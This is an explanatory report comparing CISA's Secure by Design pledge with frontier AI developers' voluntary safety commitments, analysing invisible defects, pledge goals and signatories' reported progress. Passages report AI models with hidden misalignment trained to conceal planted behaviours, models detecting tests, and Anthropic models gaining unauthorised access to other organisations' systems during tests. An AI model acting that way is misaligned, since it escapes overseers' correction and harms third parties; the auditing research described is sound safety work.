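# CISA's Secure by Design Pledge and the Voluntary Safety Commitments of Frontier AI Developers

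## Invisible defects and the parts of a voluntary promise

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to make its products safer or more secure when the law does not require it to. In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, launched one such commitment, the Secure by Design pledge. The software makers that signed it promised to work towards seven security goals within a year. From 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models also made promises to the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A company that publicly joins a voluntary safety commitment is a signatory.

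Governments ask for promises before passing laws, or instead of them, partly because major legislation typically takes years while AI systems improve from month to month, and because a rule based on thin evidence may lock in a measure that does not work (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A promise can take effect at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that early norms on access, testing and disclosure act as "soft law", shaping what later regulators can realistically demand.

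Many of the flaws these promises address are invisible defects, which buyers cannot see at purchase and which may cause no noticeable harm for a long time.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take over a machine. Vulnerabilities with the same root cause form a vulnerability class. In SQL injection, one of the best-known classes, a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a hostile visitor can add commands of their own.

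A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record is a public, numbered entry for one known vulnerability. A good CVE record includes a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of weakness types, that gives the root cause. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists only flaws that attackers have used.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models or significantly extends what they can do. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model has hidden misalignment if it tends to pursue aims its developer did not intend and ordinary testing does not reveal this tendency.

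### Why sellers gain little from fixing what nobody sees

The standard account of markets with hidden quality comes from the economist George Akerlof. His 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as the example, a "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, illustrates the account with numbers. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, each worth $2,000, and 50 lemons, each worth $1,000. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers do not. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. The good cars therefore leave the market, and the price soon drops to about $1,000.

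In the same example, a seller has little reason to improve a car. Suppose all 100 cars did stay on sale at their average value, and one owner turned a lemon into a good car. The average would rise from $1,500 to $1,510. The repair would add $1,000 of value, but the owner who paid for it would collect only $10, the same as each of the other 99 sellers. Akerlof's general point is that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

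Akerlof's own model has a harsher result, in which no cars sell at all. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p of 2 or less, owners offer only the cars with quality below p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 0.75p, less than the price. At prices above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.

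Software buyers, like Akerlof's used-car buyers, can't judge quality before they buy. Vendors can claim that their products are secure, but buyers, as Anderson and Moore put it, have no reason to trust them, so they will not pay extra for security. They do pay for new features and for products that reach the market first. The problem is worse for software because Akerlof's car owner learns the car's quality after some months of driving, while a firm can't tell from ordinary use whether its software has a security hole until an attacker exploits it.

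Hidden quality is only part of the problem. Some of the harm from an insecure product falls on people who never bought it, and better information would not make buyers pay to prevent that harm. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 2000 that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop their computer from joining an attack on someone else.

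Both problems also arise in AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Many of the possible harms also fall on third parties. Brundage and colleagues describe the lemons problem, in which less cautious developers can make claims similar to those of responsible ones without spending as much on safety work.

In 2007 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, named 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software defect, all of them preventable. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, counted ten of the 13 on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. This overlap is some evidence that software makers earn little by removing known flaws, but it is weaker than it looks because a top-25 list always has 25 entries, so a defect can stay on it while becoming much rarer.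 Old code is also expensive to rewrite, whatever the incentives.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of partial disclosure in an artificial market for AI systems with 330 participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a case themselves, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, or handed the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.

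Even this imperfect label helped a good deal. When six of the ten systems were lemons, a blind choice had a 40% chance of landing on a good one. Six systems had a high score and four of those were good, so choosing among them raised the chance to 67%. That is close to the 70% chance of a blind choice when only three systems are lemons. Participants mostly did use the label this way, and Erlei and colleagues found the effect strong enough to offset a doubling of the lemons. The benefit was smaller when nine of the ten systems were lemons. A group with complete information still handed over only about 58% of decisions, although they could pick a system that was right nine times in ten.

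The result is encouraging for promises to publish information, but a major limitation is that participants learned after every round whether the answer had been right. Buyers of software security or AI alignment get no comparable feedback.

### Three degrees of invisibility

Akerlof's sellers know exactly what they are selling. Anderson and Moore observe that in many cases even a software vendor does not know how secure its product is. How much the maker knows matters a great deal for what it can usefully promise, and it is worth separating three degrees of invisibility:

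- First degree: the buyer cannot see the flaw, but the maker can.
- Second degree: the maker knows the type of flaw, but not each instance of it.
- Third degree: the maker has no reliable test for the flaw.

Default passwords are a first-degree defect. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* defines them as universally shared passwords that are present by default across a product. A customer may notice during installation that the login looks standard, but cannot easily compare products on this before buying. The maker chose the password and can list every product that ships with it, so it can measure progress by counting those products over time, which is one of the measures CISA suggests.

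Memory-safety bugs are second-degree defects. They let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can often use them to take control of the machine. Makers have known about these bugs for decades. A hacker writing as Aleph One published a famous guide to exploiting one kind in November 1996. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, by Zabierek and Lord (2026), who earlier led the Secure by Design work at CISA, marks the guide's anniversary. But a maker does not know where the remaining bugs are in its millions of lines of code.

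A software maker can act on a whole class of mistakes at once by writing new code in a programming language that rules most of them out. How much better this is than fixing bugs one at a time depends on how many bugs there are. Anderson and Moore report Eric Rescorla's argument that in software with many undiscovered vulnerabilities, removing one makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. They contrast it with Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's study of FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. The study found that the rate of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in code that had not changed fell over six years, which suggests that the number left to find does shrink.

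Measurement is harder here than with passwords. The obvious statistic, the number of CVE records in a class, depends on both how many bugs exist and how hard people look for them. CISA warns that successful work on a class may raise the count in the short term. Defects can also become easier to find as tools improve. AI systems now find many old bugs. According to Zabierek and Lord, these bugs have been in shipping code for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago.

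Hidden misalignment is a third-degree defect. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may just have taught the model to do well on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Tests for passwords or memory bugs don't have this problem.

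Testing can find some hidden behaviours, even though no test is reliable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, in an openly available language model. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, producing 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which a helper model wrote varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Most of that gain disappeared on the models hardest to audit.

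These figures probably overstate how well a real audit would do, because the investigator knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and a developer looking at its own new model does not. They probably also understate what a developer could achieve by spending far more, since the investigator was a small model working within a fixed budget.

Developers have to make their case despite this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's published assessment of the dangers of its current models, treats known and unknown misalignment separately. It rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It lists as a limitation that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

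A company can overlook behaviour that its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records found three of the cases. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August.

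The lemons argument changes when neither buyers nor sellers can detect a defect. Akerlof noted that if both have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes ahead normally, even if the estimate is uncertain. So such a defect need not shrink the market for AI models. Sales can grow while the defect remains, and a developer that reduced it would have trouble proving that to its customers or to itself.

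### Five questions for every promise

A promise about an invisible defect has to supply some of the information that the market lacks. Whether it does so depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What is promised?
2. How is progress measured?
3. Who reports?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows failure?

The main distinction between promises is whether they commit a company to a result or to an effort. If a manufacturer promises to ship no default passwords, others can check after a year whether it has done so. Signatories of the Secure by Design pledge promise "a good-faith effort to work towards" its goals, and it is difficult to show that anyone has broken such a promise. How well progress can be measured also depends heavily on how visible the defect is. Default passwords can be counted, CVE records are a rough proxy for memory-safety bugs, and there is no agreed measure of hidden misalignment.

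The signatory, which knows the most and has the most to lose, usually does the reporting. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier research showing that sellers have reason to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. The pledge's wording allows this. CISA says that a company able to make measurable progress should document it publicly, while a company that makes none is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried and to publish its approach. Readers of the public reports may therefore overestimate how well signatories have done.

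CISA states that it neither enforces nor verifies adherence to the pledge. For AI, Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more will not be enough, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information. Some outside reviews already take place, but the developer can largely set the terms. When researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, they worked solely from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though the reviewers expect different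 terms in future.

The pledge is not legally binding, so a signatory that falls short risks its reputation and perhaps some customers. That penalty works only if customers hear about the failure and care. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, concedes that its own proposal has the same weakness, since certification may change nothing if buyers do not care enough. In other sectors, certification has mattered where market and policy conditions gave it force.

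## What the Secure by Design pledge asks of software makers

CISA launched the pledge on 8 May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco. CISA listed 68 initial signatories, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. The pledge covers enterprise software, meaning programs and cloud services that organisations buy. It does not cover physical products, such as internet-connected devices, though companies may report progress on them.

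For each of the seven goals, CISA states a core duty and suggests ways to show progress. Companies have "the discretion to decide how best they can meet and demonstrate" the duty. They may act on all their products at once or start with a few and publish a roadmap for the rest. A company that already meets a goal only needs to describe how it does so.

### The seven goals

The table lists each duty and the least demanding evidence that CISA suggests for it. The last column shows whether the duty concerns an outcome for customers, a change to the product, or only a publication.

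| Goal | Duty within one year of signing | Lightest evidence CISA suggests | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Show actions taken to measurably increase its use across products | Joining standards forums and showing how this will lead to progress | Outcome or product change |
| Default passwords | Show measurable progress towards reducing them across products | A blog post on how the company is moving past them | Product change |
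| Vulnerability classes | Show actions taken towards enabling a significant measurable reduction in one or more classes | A roadmap | Outcome in principle, but a publication is enough |
| Security patches | Show actions taken to measurably increase installation by customers | A blog post on actions that make patching easier | Outcome or product change |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Publish a policy with certain set terms | The policy itself | Publication |
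| CVE records | Label every record accurately, and issue records promptly for at least the most serious flaws | A public statement of when the company issues a record | Publication |
| Evidence of intrusions | Show a measurable increase in customers' ability to gather evidence | A roadmap for adding logs | Product change, but a publication is enough |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on the user's phone. A software maker can offer MFA, but most customers may leave it off. Patches, the updates that repair security flaws, also protect nobody until customers install them. For both goals, CISA therefore accepts either a change in the product or a change in what customers do. For MFA, a company can either switch it on by default or publish the share of users who have it. For patches, it can either make updates automatic or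 publish the share of customers running each version of a product. CISA also suggests "seat belt chimes", banners that remind users that MFA is off.

Companies that sign the pledge agree to reduce default passwords in their products, whereas some laws ban them. A company can give each unit its own random password, or make the person installing the product create a strong one. CISA also suggests reporting how many customers have stopped using default passwords. That figure matters because a safer new version doesn't protect the copies already in use.

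Evidence of intrusions mostly means logs, which record who signed in, what they changed and which data they opened. Without logs, a customer may never learn that an attacker got in. CISA suggests that software makers include basic logs in the standard version of a product and that cloud providers keep them for a set time, such as six months, at no extra charge. But its two examples of proof are documents, namely a statement of the company's logging policy and a roadmap for improving logs.

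The duties that concern only publications have the firmest wording. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outside researchers how they may look for flaws and report them. To satisfy the pledge, it has to do four things:

- authorise members of the public to test the company's products;
- promise not to pursue or recommend legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith;
- give a clear channel for reports;
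- allow researchers to disclose flaws publicly, in line with established practice.

Anyone can check a policy against these terms. At a December 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet called this kind of goal "binary", since a company either writes the policy or does not.

The pledge is also fairly specific about CVE records. Each record must carry an accurate CWE label and a Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) label, which identifies the affected product. Companies must issue records at least for every critical or high-impact flaw that customers need to patch or that attackers are exploiting. CISA asks for these "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. The minimum doesn't cover a serious flaw that a cloud provider fixes on its own servers, unless attackers have exploited it.

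Richberg told the committee why the records matter. Large organisations often test patches before installing them, and they have limited staff to do the testing. If a vendor describes a security fix as a "performance enhancement", a customer may skip it without knowing that the old version is unsafe. A proper CVE record makes that defect visible, but only after someone has found it.

### The least and the most a company could do about a vulnerability class

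The vulnerability-class goal comes closest to addressing the cause of invisible defects, but its wording is the loosest of the seven goals. Signatories promise only to show "actions taken towards enabling" a "significant" reduction in a class of vulnerability they choose. CISA does not define how large a reduction must be to count as significant.

Suppose a company has ten products and 50 CVE records from the past year. Thirty concern memory-safety bugs in old code that all ten products share. Two concern SQL injection, both on one page of one product. The company picks SQL injection as its vulnerability class and publishes a roadmap for making that product's database commands safe. CISA lists a roadmap as an example of demonstrating measurable progress, so the company can say it has met the goal before it has fixed anything.

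Suppose the company then spends a week repairing the faulty page and has no SQL injection records the next year. It can truthfully report a 100% fall in a vulnerability class. If nothing else changes, its total has fallen by 4%, from 50 records to 48, and all the memory-safety bugs remain. No one is responsible for deciding whether this was a good-faith effort, though a critic might say it was not.

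Srinivas Mukkamala, a former chief product officer of the software company Ivanti, argued to the House Committee on Homeland Security that without a set list of weaknesses to reduce, companies can interpret the goal in ways that do not produce the desired results. Rankings offer limited help, since MITRE ranked one group of memory errors 20th, while Mukkamala's own analysis found that attackers consistently targeted it most.

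The demanding version begins with the 30 memory-safety records. The company first publishes several years of CVE counts for every product, broken down by root cause, so outsiders have a baseline. It writes new code in a memory-safe language and sets dates for replacing the old shared code, starting with the parts attackers can reach from the internet. It keeps looking for bugs as hard as before and publishes the same counts each year, even if they rise at first.

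The thorough remedy for SQL injection is the parametrised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Fixing one page this way protects only that page. To address the whole class of vulnerability, the company has to make the safe method the only one its programmers can use, for instance by having its tools reject code that inserts visitors' text into commands. CISA recommends "building blocks" of this kind, which make a class of mistake impossible or much harder to introduce.

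At the hearing, Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, described a similar approach. Google gives its developers tools that produce safe code by default, she said, so that they don't have to remember every security rule. Adkins said this has kept many of the weaknesses on MITRE's top-25 list, including SQL injection, out of Google's code. Even so, she ranked reducing vulnerability classes among the pledge's hardest goals. Google can change how its own developers work, but it also relies on outside and open-source software that it doesn't control.

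There is a reasonable case for accepting roadmaps. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told the committee that his company took about six months to rewrite a relatively small code base in Rust, a memory-safe language. Other companies had told RunSafe they would need eight years or more to fully adopt some Secure by Design practices. Few large companies could finish such work in the pledge's one year, and a strict demand for results might have pushed them towards classes of vulnerability that were small and quick to fix, like the one in the example. But under the pledge's text, a roadmap for fixing one faulty page counts the same as a roadmap for an eight-year programme.

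### How industry helped to write the goals

The pledge grew out of the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for moving responsibility for security from users to the companies best able to carry it. CISA and its partners followed the strategy with a white paper on secure design, which Richberg considered too general to serve as a roadmap for software makers or their customers. In late 2023, CISA began working on a pledge with the IT Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the technology industry in its dealings with the agency.

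Richberg co-led the work from the industry side. He testified that CISA drafted the text but was open to suggestions on both content and structure, and that the text was redrafted five or six times. Schwartz and O'Grady write in *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge* that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, also worked with CISA after an initial release and was pleased that the agency took feedback.

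Companies that signed the pledge had to accept all of its goals. Richberg told the committee that CISA was "adamant" about this "all or nothing" rule. His later article, *Secure by Design*, describes it as something CISA and its industry partners agreed on. The difference is small, but the testimony gives CISA more of the credit for pushing for a stronger pledge.

The rule stops a company from signing on the strength of one goal it has already met. It also puts pressure on the drafters to keep every goal low, since a single goal that looks too hard can put a company off the whole pledge. For example, the drafters discussed requiring a phishing-resistant form of MFA, which ties the login to a particular device, but decided that this was too demanding for small start-ups. Text-message codes are a weak form of MFA because attackers can intercept them, but Richberg said any second factor was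 better than a password alone.

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was not entirely satisfied and asked whether the floor set by the pledge shouldn't be secure. Adkins thought the industry was ready to move. She said that passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key held on a device, had become the easiest option to use and were far safer, and that it was time to retire text-message authentication in the United States. Richberg answered that the first pledge was a proof of concept and that a later version could ask for more.

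The all-or-nothing rule is also weaker than it sounds. A signatory has to work on all seven goals, but "it's not mandatory that you make progress on them," Richberg told the committee. For most of the goals, the signatory also picks the products, the method and the evidence. For example, it can choose the easiest class of vulnerability to work on.

Fortinet had an interest in goals that it could reach. According to the company's own account in SDxCentral's *Fortinet’s Progress on Its Secure by Design Pledge Commitments*, Richberg helped draft the pledge. Fortinet had already met many of the goals before it signed, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. The goals may still be good ones. People who build software know which changes are practical, and CISA needed companies to sign. But Fortinet's case suggests that for some of the larger signatories,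 the pledge partly described what they were already doing.

### How anyone would know

Each company's year starts on the day it signs, so the first 68 signatories had until May 2025. Companies choose the order in which they work on the goals and write their own accounts of what they have done. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to these accounts, with a disclaimer that the agency endorses none of the companies or products listed. CISA doesn't verify the accounts, and there are no penalties for falling short, as *Tech Companies Promise 'Secure by Design' Products* (Rashid, 2024) noted at the launch.

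Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at CISA who helped lead the project, defended this design in late 2024 in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Asked whether CISA would remove companies that signed for the publicity and then did little, Cable said it would probably keep them on the list. He argued that customers and the public should be able to see whether a company has followed through, and that they will notice if it has published nothing a year after signing.

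This argument has some force, because removing a company would hide its failure from anyone who looked at the list later. But a customer would notice the failure only by finding the list of signatories, comparing it with the page of reports, and knowing when the company's year ended. Meanwhile, a company that has published no report still appears on a government website as a signatory.

A company that tried but made no measurable progress may tell only CISA, in which case outsiders can't distinguish it from one that never tried. The method also doesn't separate good reports from thin ones. The imaginary company above with the small roadmap and the one with years of data would both have a link next to their names.

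CISA planned to track some goals itself. Cable said the agency was collecting data on CVE records and disclosure policies, both of which are public. It had no comparable source for default passwords or vulnerability classes and relied on what companies published about them, so those goals were much harder for the agency to check.

Cable wanted a civil-society organisation, which he did not name, to give an overall verdict. He said the main reason was independence, more than a shortage of staff. CISA did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter". The concern was sensible, because an agency that has persuaded hundreds of companies to join has its own reasons to call the project a success. Cable expected the outside body to work from criteria and reports that were already public, so it could say that a report was vague or incomplete, but it could not tell whether an accurate-looking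 one left out the worst product.

CISA also held regular meetings at which about 150 people from signatory companies heard a couple of peers describe their progress. Participants could not attribute what they heard to anyone. Cable said this let specialists talk candidly and learn from one another. The meetings may well have helped companies that wanted to improve, but customers did not see the discussions.

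### Whether a promise without penalties can bind

Some security specialists dismissed the pledge at once. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, called it "a PR stunt" in ReversingLabs' *Will CISA's Secure by Design pledge be a catalyst for better software*. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, was less critical and saw the pledge as an exchange in which companies could market themselves alongside CISA and CISA could spread its advice about passwords and patching.

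In ISMS.online's *Why Vendors May Struggle to Maintain “Secure by Design” Momentum*, Patrick Tiquet of Keeper Security said the pledge gives vendors no incentive to follow through beyond ethical responsibility. Taimur Ijlal of Netify expected many software providers to hold back without market forces or legal demands. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann doubted that the pledge would change the industry or much affect the decisions of security chiefs at the companies that signed. IT Brew's *CISA secure-by-design pledge endorsed by dozens of major tech and cybersecurity firms* (2024) reports that Thielemann also objected to leaving out physical products, since so many of them now run on software.

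Mukkamala cited to the House Committee on Homeland Security a voluntary programme for building security into software that the Department of Homeland Security and Carnegie Mellon University had started in 2005. Vendors said they would follow it, but nearly 20 years later Congress was holding a hearing on the same problem. "We can't afford good faith in safety," Mukkamala wrote. He wanted each vendor to list the products its pledge covered and give a timeline, and he wanted Congress to make software makers liable for harm. The precedent is worth taking seriously, but he gave no figures for what the earlier programme had achieved, and it may have reduced the problem without ending it.

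Fry's testimony contains more direct evidence for the critics, although Fry supported the pledge. Fry said that makers of industrial control systems had for a long time mostly just discussed how to become secure by design, and that they assigned engineers to the work after the EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into effect. This is one witness's impression, and the pledge did not cover these companies' physical products, but it fits the critics' view that companies commit staff when a law requires it.

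Defenders reply that a stricter pledge would have had fewer signatories. Garbarino told the hearing that the initiative "has worked because it has been voluntary", and that CISA would lose companies' cooperation if it forced requirements on them that they could not meet. David Bradbury, chief security officer of the login company Okta, a signatory, expected the pledge to succeed because its goals were "reachable, clearly articulated, and universally applicable". Google, which also signed, told The Record that it might not agree with every detail but thought the pledge a great step forward.

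The number of signatories grew quickly, from 68 in May 2024 to more than 250 by December. This growth is good evidence that an easy promise attracts companies, and it counts somewhat against Ijlal's prediction, but it is little evidence of what the companies did after signing. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro pointed out that the signatories were a very small fraction of the world's software developers. Many small companies, whose products get little scrutiny until they fail, had not joined.

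Cable told The Record that the pledge was helping companies make small improvements faster than before, and he pointed to around 15 early reports of concrete progress. He did not expect companies to transform everything in a year. Timothy Chick of Carnegie Mellon University told ReversingLabs that pledges can work because people and organisations are more likely to do what they have publicly committed to, and because others follow once a few industry leaders have joined. In one small example, Fry said that RunSafe's pledge had sped up its plans to be more open about the security of its software.

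These accounts make it plausible that a pledge can help a willing company make progress. For example, a security team that wants a budget for MFA can point to a public deadline. The accounts are much weaker evidence about unwilling companies, which are the companies that penalties are meant to influence. A public commitment also works best when outsiders can see whether it has been kept, and they mostly can't see this for several of the seven goals.

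The two sides have similar views on the role of customers. Tiquet thought that the pledge would become a basic expectation if buyers insisted on it and checked that vendors were following through. Richberg, who helped write the pledge, told the committee that the approach "will only succeed if it is valued by the marketplace". He had found that few executives at major companies had heard of Secure by Design, though nearly all were willing to consider it when buying.

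Richberg suggested a logo showing that a company had signed, and a campaign to make buyers aware of it. Buyers would learn much less from such a logo than from the accuracy scores in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Any enterprise software maker can sign the pledge by emailing CISA, and it stays on the list whether or not it makes progress. Buyers would learn more by following the advice in Richberg's article to ask each vendor what it has done about the goals.

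## What signatories reported

Far more companies signed the pledge than reported on it. CISA launched it with 68 signatories, and ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* put the total above 180 by about the end of July 2024. Cobb (2024), in *CISA's Secure By Design*, counted 199 in early September, and The Record reported 248 at the halfway mark in November. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267.

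The newest count, 367 signatories as of June 2026, is less certain. It comes from Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), which cites CISA's list. The figure may be correct, but it differs from 267 by only one digit, so it could also be a typo. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) refers only to "hundreds of companies".

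### How many reported

At six months, Cable knew of about 15 concrete reports. At the end of June 2025, when the first signatories' year was over, CISA's progress page had entries for about ten companies. Between 68 and about 180 companies had reached their deadline by then, so the page covered between 6% and 15% of them. It covered less than 4% of all 267 signatories, but that total includes companies that signed after June 2024 and still had time left.

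Even that range is only a rough guide, because the page left out some signatories that had published reports. It had no entry for Google or Microsoft, although both had published long accounts of their work and Easterly had held both up as examples. It also omitted Sophos, a security company that had published its plans in 2024 and released its full report a month later. Cable had said that CISA was asking signatories to send in their blog posts and reports, so the page may mostly show which companies did.

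The page also makes some companies' reporting look fuller than it was, because some entries covered only one or two of the seven goals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was listed for one post about MFA, and Cloudflare for one about vulnerability classes. Ivanti's entry linked to its disclosure policy and to news that the CVE programme had authorised the company to issue its own records.

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, complained that six months into the pledge, many signatories had not shared tangible progress, which left "a troubling accountability gap". In the same post, Bugcrowd praised Tenable and Trend Micro for detailed reports and Vanta for regular updates. It also called on CISA to publish an annual report to hold lagging companies to account. Cable had said that CISA intended to publish its own reports at some point.

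The complaint was a little early, since every signatory still had at least half of its year left. Bugcrowd sells the vulnerability disclosure programmes called for in the pledge, so it benefits if signatories feel pressure to act. But it is also a signatory, and the short list on CISA's page in June 2025 suggests that the problem continued after the first deadline passed.

### The figures

Most of the published figures come from a few accounts. *Sophos’ Secure by Design 2025 Progress* (McKerchar, 2025) compares what Sophos promised in 2024 with what it did on each of the seven goals. *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes* (Pulla, Trishna and Lilly) covers Cloudflare's work on a single goal. Arynn Crow, who manages account protection at AWS, wrote about MFA in November 2024. Microsoft published a one-year report in spring 2025, and The Record collected statements from five signatories,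 including Okta, at the six-month mark.

Signatories made three kinds of claims: outcomes with numbers, changes to defaults, and descriptions of effort or intent. The table lists the most informative numbers.

| Company | Goal | Reported figure | Starting point | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | MFA | More than 750,000 root users enabled it between April and October 2024 | Not given | The total number of root users |
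| GitHub (owned by Microsoft) | MFA | Almost 50% of contributing users have it | Not given | The share before the pledge |
| Okta | MFA | 91% of administrators use it | Not given | Ordinary users |
| Sophos | MFA | Over 20% of logins to its management website use passkeys | Zero, because passkeys were new | The share of users, as opposed to logins |
| Sophos | Security patches | 99.41% of firewalls get urgent fixes automatically | Not given | Whether the share has risen |
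| Microsoft | Security patches | A new update method cuts the time to adopt updates by 60% | Not given | How many computers use it |
| Cloudflare | Vulnerability classes | 79% fewer secrets in code | Previous quarter | The number of secrets |
| Cloudflare | Vulnerability classes | 44% fewer potential injection flaws | Not given | The number of flaws, and how many were real |

The 750,000 new enrolments at AWS are hard to interpret without the total number of root users, the owner logins that have full control over AWS accounts. They would be 75% of one million root users but only 7.5% of ten million. The count also starts in April 2024, a month before the pledge. Crow adds that registrations for phishing-resistant MFA more than doubled after AWS introduced passkeys in June, but gives no starting figure.

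Secondary reports can also overstate figures like these. Crow wrote in a post that enabling MFA prevents more than 99% of password-related attacks, a claim about MFA in general. Computer Weekly presented the number as an effect of AWS's policy change, which is a much stronger claim.

Sophos's passkey figure is the easiest to interpret because it started from zero. In 2024 Sophos promised to add passkeys and publish how many people adopted them. It launched them that November, and by July 2025 they accounted for more than a fifth of logins. Sophos also stopped accepting text-message codes, which the pledge's drafters had been willing to allow.

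The other Sophos percentage, 99.41%, is more impressive but is weaker evidence of progress. Sophos has long sent urgent fixes to its firewalls automatically, so the share may have been about the same before the pledge. The figure also excludes full firmware updates, which bring further security benefits but which customers still had to install or schedule themselves.

Microsoft writes that it "has made measurable increases in the installation of security patches" and gives automatic installation as one of the reasons, but it does not publish an installation rate. Fortinet's security chief, Carl Windsor, similarly told The Record that automatic updates had "measurably increased the uptake" of patches, but gave no number. If both companies measured an increase, they have the figures to show how large it was.

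Cloudflare's percentages concern the hardest goal to measure, and they need the most careful interpretation. "Secrets" here are passwords and access keys that programmers leave in source code by mistake. Cloudflare's tools scan every proposed change to its code and block the change if they detect a secret or an injection flaw. This is close to the approach CISA recommends. The 79% fall in secrets is for one quarter of 2024 compared with the quarter before.

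But the tools count alerts, some of which are false. Cloudflare tuned its rules over the same period to produce fewer false alarms, which could lower the count by itself. Suppose a scan gives 100 alerts about injection flaws, 50 of them real. If better rules remove 40 of the false alarms and programmers fix four real flaws, the count falls to 56. The company could report a 44% reduction, although real flaws fell by only 8%. New rules may also have caught flaws that the old ones missed, which would make the true improvement larger than it looks. Absolute counts, split into real flaws and false alarms, would show which effect was bigger, but Pulla and colleagues do not give them.

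### Changes of default

Several companies changed their products' default settings or removed the unsafe option altogether. These changes are often better evidence than a percentage, because any customer can check them by trying to sign in.

In October 2024 Microsoft made MFA mandatory for the websites where administrators manage its Azure cloud platform and two related products. AWS began requiring MFA in May 2024 for the root users of some large customers, and by June 2025 it had extended the rule to the root users of every type of account, as AWS (2025) announced. Under such a rule, a root user without MFA should no longer be able to sign in, so the total missing from Crow's post matters less.

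Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, strengthened its login security in steps. The titles of its posts on CISA's progress page describe first letting administrators require MFA, then automatically disabling passwords that had leaked onto the dark web, and finally blocking password-only logins by November 2025. The first step helps only customers whose administrators choose to require MFA, while the last applies whether or not they act.

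These changes also have limits. Microsoft has been working with customers to "reduce extensions", so some got extra time, but it does not state how many. AWS's rule covers only root users, not the other people who log in to a customer's account. Fortinet turned on automatic updates by default only for its entry-level devices, so customers with larger ones presumably still have to opt in. Windsor himself wrote in November 2025, in *CISA's 'Secure by Design' Pledge*, that secure-by-design practice was neither mandatory nor uniformly applied, and that customers did not fully understand it.

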